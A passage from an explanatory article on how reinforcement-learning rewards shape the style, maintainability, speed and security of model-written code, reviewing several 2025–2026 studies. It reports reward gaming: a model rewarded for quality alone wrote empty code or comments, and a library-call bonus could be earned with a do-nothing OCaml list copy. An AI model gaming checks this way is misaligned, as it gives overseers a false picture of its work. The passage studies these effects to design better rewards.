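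Ye and colleagues gave 2,735 Python tasks to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, and scored the results against human code written before 2022. The models' code scored slightly higher on average. It outscored the human version in 57% of tasks taken from open-source projects and 51% of those from LeetCode, but GPT-5's code did so on only 42% of the LeetCode tasks.

The human and model code scored similarly but had different faults. For each of 1,000 sampled tasks, the researchers paired the most readable of the five models' answers with the human code and examined the less readable program. The table shows how often they recorded four of the faults. The human and model groups differ in size, so the order within each column matters more than a comparison across a row.

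| Fault | When the human code was less readable | When the model's code was less readable |
|---|---|---|
| Missing comments | 60 | 10 |
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
| Excessive complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |

The models' most common fault was needlessly complicated code, which is also the main objection to nilenso's recursive helpers. But there is no sign that rewarding correctness caused it. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in readability scores between solutions that passed their tests and those that failed. If that held for programs written for the same problem, then under the covariance rule, the average readability score should change little. Individual habits could still spread, as long as their effects on the score cancelled out.

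Maintainers may reject code that passes a project's tests. In METR's study, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects, nearly all of which had passed the automated tests. Even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged human code, they would have rejected about half of the passing changes. Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's standards, but others were for faults the tests had missed, so style explains only part of the gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions.

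The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many failures of the automated tests were replaced by rejections for code quality alone, and the share of acceptable changes hardly grew. The next model METR tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved mainly in code quality. Better test results therefore don't guarantee better code quality, but they don't rule it out. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after criticism.

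Maintainers sometimes object to code that behaves correctly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a project would accept a model's changes. The AI company Cognition built the test with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. In one task, the model has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that handles every warning a program prints. When a warning was several lines long, the maintainers wanted the whole message to go through the new function, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to the error output.

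Both versions print the same text, but if a programmer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. An ordinary output test can't detect this problem because it only appears once someone changes the code. FrontierCode detects it by requiring code to use the function correctly in order to pass.

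Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the newer version of the test, has larger tasks and 43% more of these conditions. At its release in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the models Cognition compared, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. A change scores zero if it breaks any essential condition, whether for correctness or design. The scores therefore show that strong models often fall short of what maintainers want, but not how often readability is the reason.

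Reports from companies look better, at least on the surface. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled between early 2025 and April 2026, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

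This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence about maintainability, because developers reverse a change when it breaks something, not when it is tedious to read. Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A needlessly long helper or a hidden exception could pass this lighter review and cause trouble only years later.

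The most direct way to measure maintainability is to test how easily other programmers can change the code. He, Agarwal and colleagues cite one controlled experiment that did this and found no penalty when later developers extended code that people had written with AI help. A similar experiment could test the effect of correctness-only training. Programmers would take working solutions to the same problems from a model before and after training, and add a feature to each without knowing which version wrote it. The time they took and the mistakes they made would show whether the new style was harder to maintain.

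## Can style be steered without losing correctness?

The obvious way to steer style is to reward it along with correctness. Le Bronnec and colleagues added a penalty for near-copies to the reward without reducing accuracy, but the penalty encouraged variety rather than any particular style. Other researchers have rewarded style more directly, usually with automatic code checkers.

### Adding a quality score

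Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a tool that looks for faults such as unused code, excessive complexity, missing docstrings, weak encryption and overly broad exception handling. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor note to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the total weight of a program's findings, then:

quality = 1 ÷ (1 + W)

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

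Format measures whether the code is presented in one properly marked block, and correctness is the share of tests passed. With these weights, quality can outweigh correctness. A clean program that fails every test earns 0.70, while a program that passes every test but has two low-severity findings (weight 1 each) earns about 0.67.

The researchers used GRPO to train three small models on 200 Python problems, and trained control copies without the quality term. They had another language model write the problems because standard benchmark tasks were too simple to bring out many of the faults.

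| Model | Quality score, control → quality reward | Tests passed, control → quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

Code quality rose in all three models, but OLMo, the weakest, wrote correct code less often. The reward weights may explain this, since a model that seldom passes the tests can raise its reward more easily by tidying a wrong program than by fixing it. But a single comparison can't rule out chance.

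A higher score could just mean that a model had learned to satisfy the tool. To check this, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models without saying which model wrote which. The raters preferred the quality-trained model's code in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. This model also passed more tests, so some of that preference may have been for correct code.

In one pair, the control's program catches an error for list positions that don't exist, although it only collects positions that do. The quality-trained model's version leaves out this needless error handling and an unused import. It also calls Python's `sum` function where the control adds up the numbers in a loop. But it begins with an unnecessary special case for an empty list, for which the rest of the function would return 0 anyway.

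### Why quality can't be the only reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, first tried rewarding quality alone, on a set of security tasks. The model learned to write empty code or comments, which contain no defects for a checker to find. The researchers then combined quality with correctness:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

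The quality score is 1 if the checker finds nothing wrong and 0 otherwise, and code that doesn't run gets a total reward of −1. When quality and correctness have equal weight, only a program that is both clean and correct gets 1. A clean program that fails every test gets 0.5, the same as a correct program with one flaw.

The maintainability scores come from MyPy, a tool that checks whether a Python program declares its types and uses them consistently. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 519 problems.

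| Approach | Passes tests | No MyPy findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Prompt asking for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuning on maintainable solutions | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, correctness only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

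The combined reward greatly changed the model's use of type declarations, and the model still passed as many tests as it did after correctness-only training. This aspect of style is probably easy to steer without losing correctness, because declaring a type in Python doesn't normally change what a program does.

Correctness-only training hardly affected the MyPy results, but it made programs much less secure in another set of tasks involving database queries. A program can paste a user's text into a query, or it can use placeholders that keep the text separate. Both methods can return the same rows for ordinary input, but pasting lets an attacker insert commands. After correctness-only training, the number of secure programs from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 75 of 85 to 5, while the share passing the tests rose from 65% to 87%. Two smaller models changed in the same direction.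 With the combined reward, all 85 of the largest model's programs were secure and 86% passed. The choice of method isn't purely a matter of style, because the two behave differently under attack, but this change in an unrewarded habit is much larger than nilenso's fall from 7% to 2%.

Rewarding quality alone doesn't always produce empty programs. In the maintainability experiment, it cut the pass rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 19.7% to 4.4%, but the 7-billion-parameter model lost only 2.5 points. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) also saw no general collapse in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. They used GRPO to train four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard problems from AceCode-87K. One of their five rewards was a program's Pylint score, which is out of ten, divided by ten. Pylint checks Python code for style problems and likely errors.

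When trained with the Pylint reward and no tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 88.4% to 85.4% on HumanEval but rose from 82.5% to 86.2% on MBPP. A second model of the same general type improved slightly on both. A model that almost never writes an empty program may not learn that empty programs earn a high reward.

Ouyang and colleagues added the Pylint score to a reward that already covered format, syntax and test results. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the MBPP score stayed at 85.7% and the HumanEval score slipped from 88.4% to 87.2%. DiffuCoder, which fills in a whole program over several passes instead of writing from left to right, did badly with combined rewards. Training with all four at once lowered its HumanEval score from 65.2% to 57.3%. It scored 64.6% when the same rewards were introduced one at a time. The researchers measured only pass@1 and acknowledge that measuring readability or maintainability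 could have given different results.

### Penalising the right token

When one score covers a whole program, a penalty for an unused import also falls on the sound logic below it. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, instead calculate a reward for each token:

reward at a token = weighted sum of syntax, linter, KL and task-specific rewards at that token

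The linter is Ruff, which checks Python for style faults, common mistakes and possible security problems. The software traces each finding to the tokens that caused it, so an unused import would lower the reward only for the import line. A test result isn't tied to particular tokens, so the software spreads the reward from it evenly over the program's code.

The researchers used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, the same model nilenso started from, and its pass@1 on MBPP rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. But they report no separate measure of style and no comparison with the same rewards applied to whole programs, so it is unclear whether the code became tidier or whether the token-level rewards helped.

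The method suits faults with a clear location. It would be harder to apply to nilenso's recursive helpers, where each line can be fine by itself but a library call would have replaced them all.

### Rewarding speed

Two correct programs can also differ in how fast they run, which a computer can measure without any judgement of taste. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B on tasks that each come with a plain baseline program and a faster one by an expert. A correct program earns at least 0.15. It can earn more according to how much of the gap in running time it closes:

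share of gap closed = (baseline time − program's time) ÷ (baseline time − expert's time)

The share is kept between 0 and 1. Beating the baseline adds 0.16 to the reward, and matching the expert adds another 0.10. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program takes 2 and the model's takes 4, the model saves 6 of the 8 seconds the expert saves, so its reward is 6/8 + 0.16, or 0.91. Failed programs receive between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on how far they get before failing.

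The table gives results on 306 new tasks, with counts calculated from the published percentages. "Slow" means correct but no faster than the baseline.

| Reward | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Slow share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25 | 9 | 26.5% |
| Correctness only | 97 | 56 | 36.6% |
| Running time only | 97 | 19 | 16.4% |
| Speed and correctness, no partial credit | 95 | 26 | 21.5% |
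| Full reward | 142 | 25 | 15.0% |

Compared with correctness-only training, the full reward cut the slow share from 36.6% to 15.0%, and the model solved slightly more tasks. But the full reward added partial credit for failed programs as well as a reward for speed. Without that credit, the speed reward produced about as many fast programs as correctness-only training, and its slow share was lower only because the model wrote fewer correct but slow programs. A correctness reward with the same partial credit would have been a better control.

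The results don't show that correctness-only training made the model's code slower. The starting model solved only 34 tasks, and the additional tasks the trained model solved may have been ones where fast code is harder to write.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that adding a simple reward for shorter running times to a pass/fail reward changed the results by at most 1.4 percentage points. According to the paper, noisy timing, weak tests and credit for fast but wrong programs can all spoil the training.

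### Giving the model larger building blocks

*Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) combines a quality reward with a change in how the model builds a program. Kadam, of the software company Cerby, wanted to reduce bloated code written for unfamiliar software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for working with a particular product or system.

The method searches an SDK's source code for chains of two to four functions in which each function returns a type the next one accepts. It groups similar chains and turns each group into an option, a pattern of calls the model can choose as a single step. While the model carries out an option, the software blocks calls that don't belong to the pattern but lets the model choose names and values. Training moves from single calls to short chains and then to full programs, and keeps the options the model has learned to use reliably.

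The reward combines how far a program gets when it runs, how well its output agrees with that of the other samples, and bonuses for quality. The bonuses favour known patterns and fewer calls, and discourage code that is redundant or reimplements what the SDK already provides. Kadam tested the method on 12 SDKs that were largely unfamiliar to Qwen3-32B.

| Training | pass@1 | Average length of passing programs | SDK calls |
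|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, execution reward only | 52.7% | 71.3 tokens | 4.9 |
| GRPO, full reward and staged tasks | 55.4% | 66.8 tokens | 4.4 |
| Option-GRPO, full reward and staged tasks | 61.4% | 52.0 tokens | 3.2 |

The paper's main comparison is between the first and last rows, but those runs had different rewards. Kadam acknowledges this and points to the second row as the fairer control. Under the same reward schedule, the options added 6.0 points to pass@1, shortened the code by 22% and cut SDK calls by 27%. The quality reward, the agreement reward and the staged tasks together shortened the code by only about 6%, and Kadam didn't test them separately. In this experiment, changing the steps available to the model shortened the code more than changing the reward did.

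The tests are another weakness, because software generated them from the SDKs' type declarations. For full programs, only 76.6% of the solutions that passed also matched a reference output. The method still beat ordinary GRPO by 51.8% to 43.6% on 132 tasks from the SDKs' official tutorials, scored against reference outputs. But that comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the options from the effect of the different reward. The benefit also depends on the SDK, and the gain over ordinary GRPO shrank to 0.7 points where few functions fitted together.

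A version for OCaml seems feasible because OCaml's library functions have precise types. One option might be `List.filter` followed by `List.map`, and blocking other calls would prevent the model from inventing functions like `split_on_comma`. If nilenso's model avoids the library because it misremembers it, this would address the misremembering, while a penalty for recursion would only discourage the recursion that results.

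### Leaving the reward alone

Developers can also try to control style before, during or after correctness-only training. Beforehand, they can fine-tune the starting model on code in the preferred style. Yao and colleagues' fine-tuning raised the share of programs with no MyPy findings from 15.8% to 86.9% but lowered correctness by 6.4 points. They didn't follow it with correctness-only reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the style would have lasted. The covariance rule gives some reason to think it would, because a style that a model already uses nearly all the time should change slowly. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the starting model's habits didn't reliably predict which format would become dominant.

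Choosing a stronger starting model may help too. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code and ran new experiments. Across 13 current models, those that solved more contest problems also had far fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96), but their code didn't run noticeably faster. The models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the correlation why the stronger ones had fewer warnings.

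A stronger KL penalty can at best preserve the model's starting mix of styles, and it may slow a weak model's learning. No one seems to have tested whether the penalty preserves coding habits such as using library functions. The closest test is Zhao and colleagues' work on answer formats, which had mixed results.

Style instructions are easy to add when using a model, and researchers have tested them more thoroughly. Kadam's review includes an experiment with four models, among them Claude Opus 5.5. With a single attempt per task, general instructions to write good code increased maintainability warnings for every model and hardly changed the code's complexity. This was a hard test for the instructions because the tasks used to measure maintainability already specified what kind of code to write. A specific instruction, such as "use `List` functions where possible", might work better than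 general advice, but a model that has almost stopped using a style may be harder to steer back to it.

Another option is to generate several programs and keep the one that automatic checks rank highest. With the same number of calls to the model, this matched or beat instructions, planning and self-criticism on most of the measures that the ranking didn't use. Kadam then compared it with 66 published techniques on one model. Only one technique clearly beat it at the goal that technique was designed for, and about two such wins would be expected by chance.

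Selecting samples by style can work only if the model still varies its style. If 30% of a model's samples use library functions, a set of four has a 76% chance of including at least one that does. If training has reduced the share to 2%, the chance is 8%. Training that concentrates a model on one style therefore makes other styles harder to recover later.

Automatic rewriting doesn't depend on that variety. A formatter can make all quotation marks the same without affecting what a program does, but replacing a recursive helper with library calls requires understanding the code. Kadam tested a loop in which a model revises its program in response to a checker's warnings and keeps a revision only if it passes the problem's public tests. The loop removed just over 60% of maintainability warnings, but for all four models, a judging model rated the revised code lower than code chosen as the best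 of four samples.

The loop also reduced pass@1 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, by up to 9.9 points compared with a single attempt. There was no clear loss on contest problems published after the models' training, but those results were too imprecise to rule out a loss of less than about six points. Kadam suggests that the models may have seen the HumanEval+ problems in training, or that they were already so close to a perfect score that almost any change would lower it.

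### A style score is also a target

Kadam also trained two Gemma 4 models by reinforcement learning with a reward that combined test results and checker warnings. The trained models' code had about 14 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than the untrained models' single attempts. But people didn't rate it clearly higher than the untrained models' best-of-four selections. On a five-point scale, it scored only 0.07 points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

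Many studies would miss this kind of problem. Of the 124 training studies in Kadam's review, only 15 measured any aspect of quality they weren't trying to improve. Yao and colleagues scored their models with the same checkers that supplied the reward, so their gains could include tricks that satisfy MyPy without helping a reader. The blind human comparison by Robeyns and Aitchison is stronger evidence, although it covered only one model.

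It is easy to imagine how a style reward for OCaml could go wrong. If the reward gave a bonus for each library call, a model could earn it with this line, which does nothing except copy the list:

```ocaml
let names = List.map (fun name -> name) names
```

Penalizing every `let rec` might push the model back to loops and mutation. It would also penalize recursion on trees, where no ready-made function may fit.

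One safeguard is to give the style bonus only to programs that pass their tests, so empty and broken programs get no bonus for being tidy. Jing and colleagues apply this principle to speed by giving even the slowest correct program a higher reward than any failed one.

GRPO makes the effect of such a bonus hard to control. Suppose that three of eight samples pass and earn 1, and one of the three gets an extra 0.05 for using the library. Its advantage is +1.36, compared with +1.26 for the other two, so style matters only a little. But if all eight pass and four of them get the bonus, the advantages are +1 and −1. As with partial credit for compiling, a small difference in reward produces a full-sized advantage. This is useful if the style score is good, because the model can keep learning style from problems it has already mastered. If the score has a flaw, the model will learn to exploit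 it on those same problems.

Projects disagree about what good style is, and even a score that no model could game would have to be based on one definition. Robeyns and Aitchison's tool penalises missing docstrings, which makes sense for a shared library but less for a ten-line script. In OCaml, one team may welcome a loop that updates a local mutable total, while another may want a fold. Training one model on a single fixed score would impose the same preference on both teams.

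A more flexible approach could include a project's style rules in the prompt, score the model on following them, and vary the rules between training problems. The model would then have to learn to follow a project's style instead of acquiring one of its own. None of the training experiments described here tried this. The approach would need a reliable check for every rule, and rules such as "use a helper only when it makes the code clearer" are hard to check automatically.
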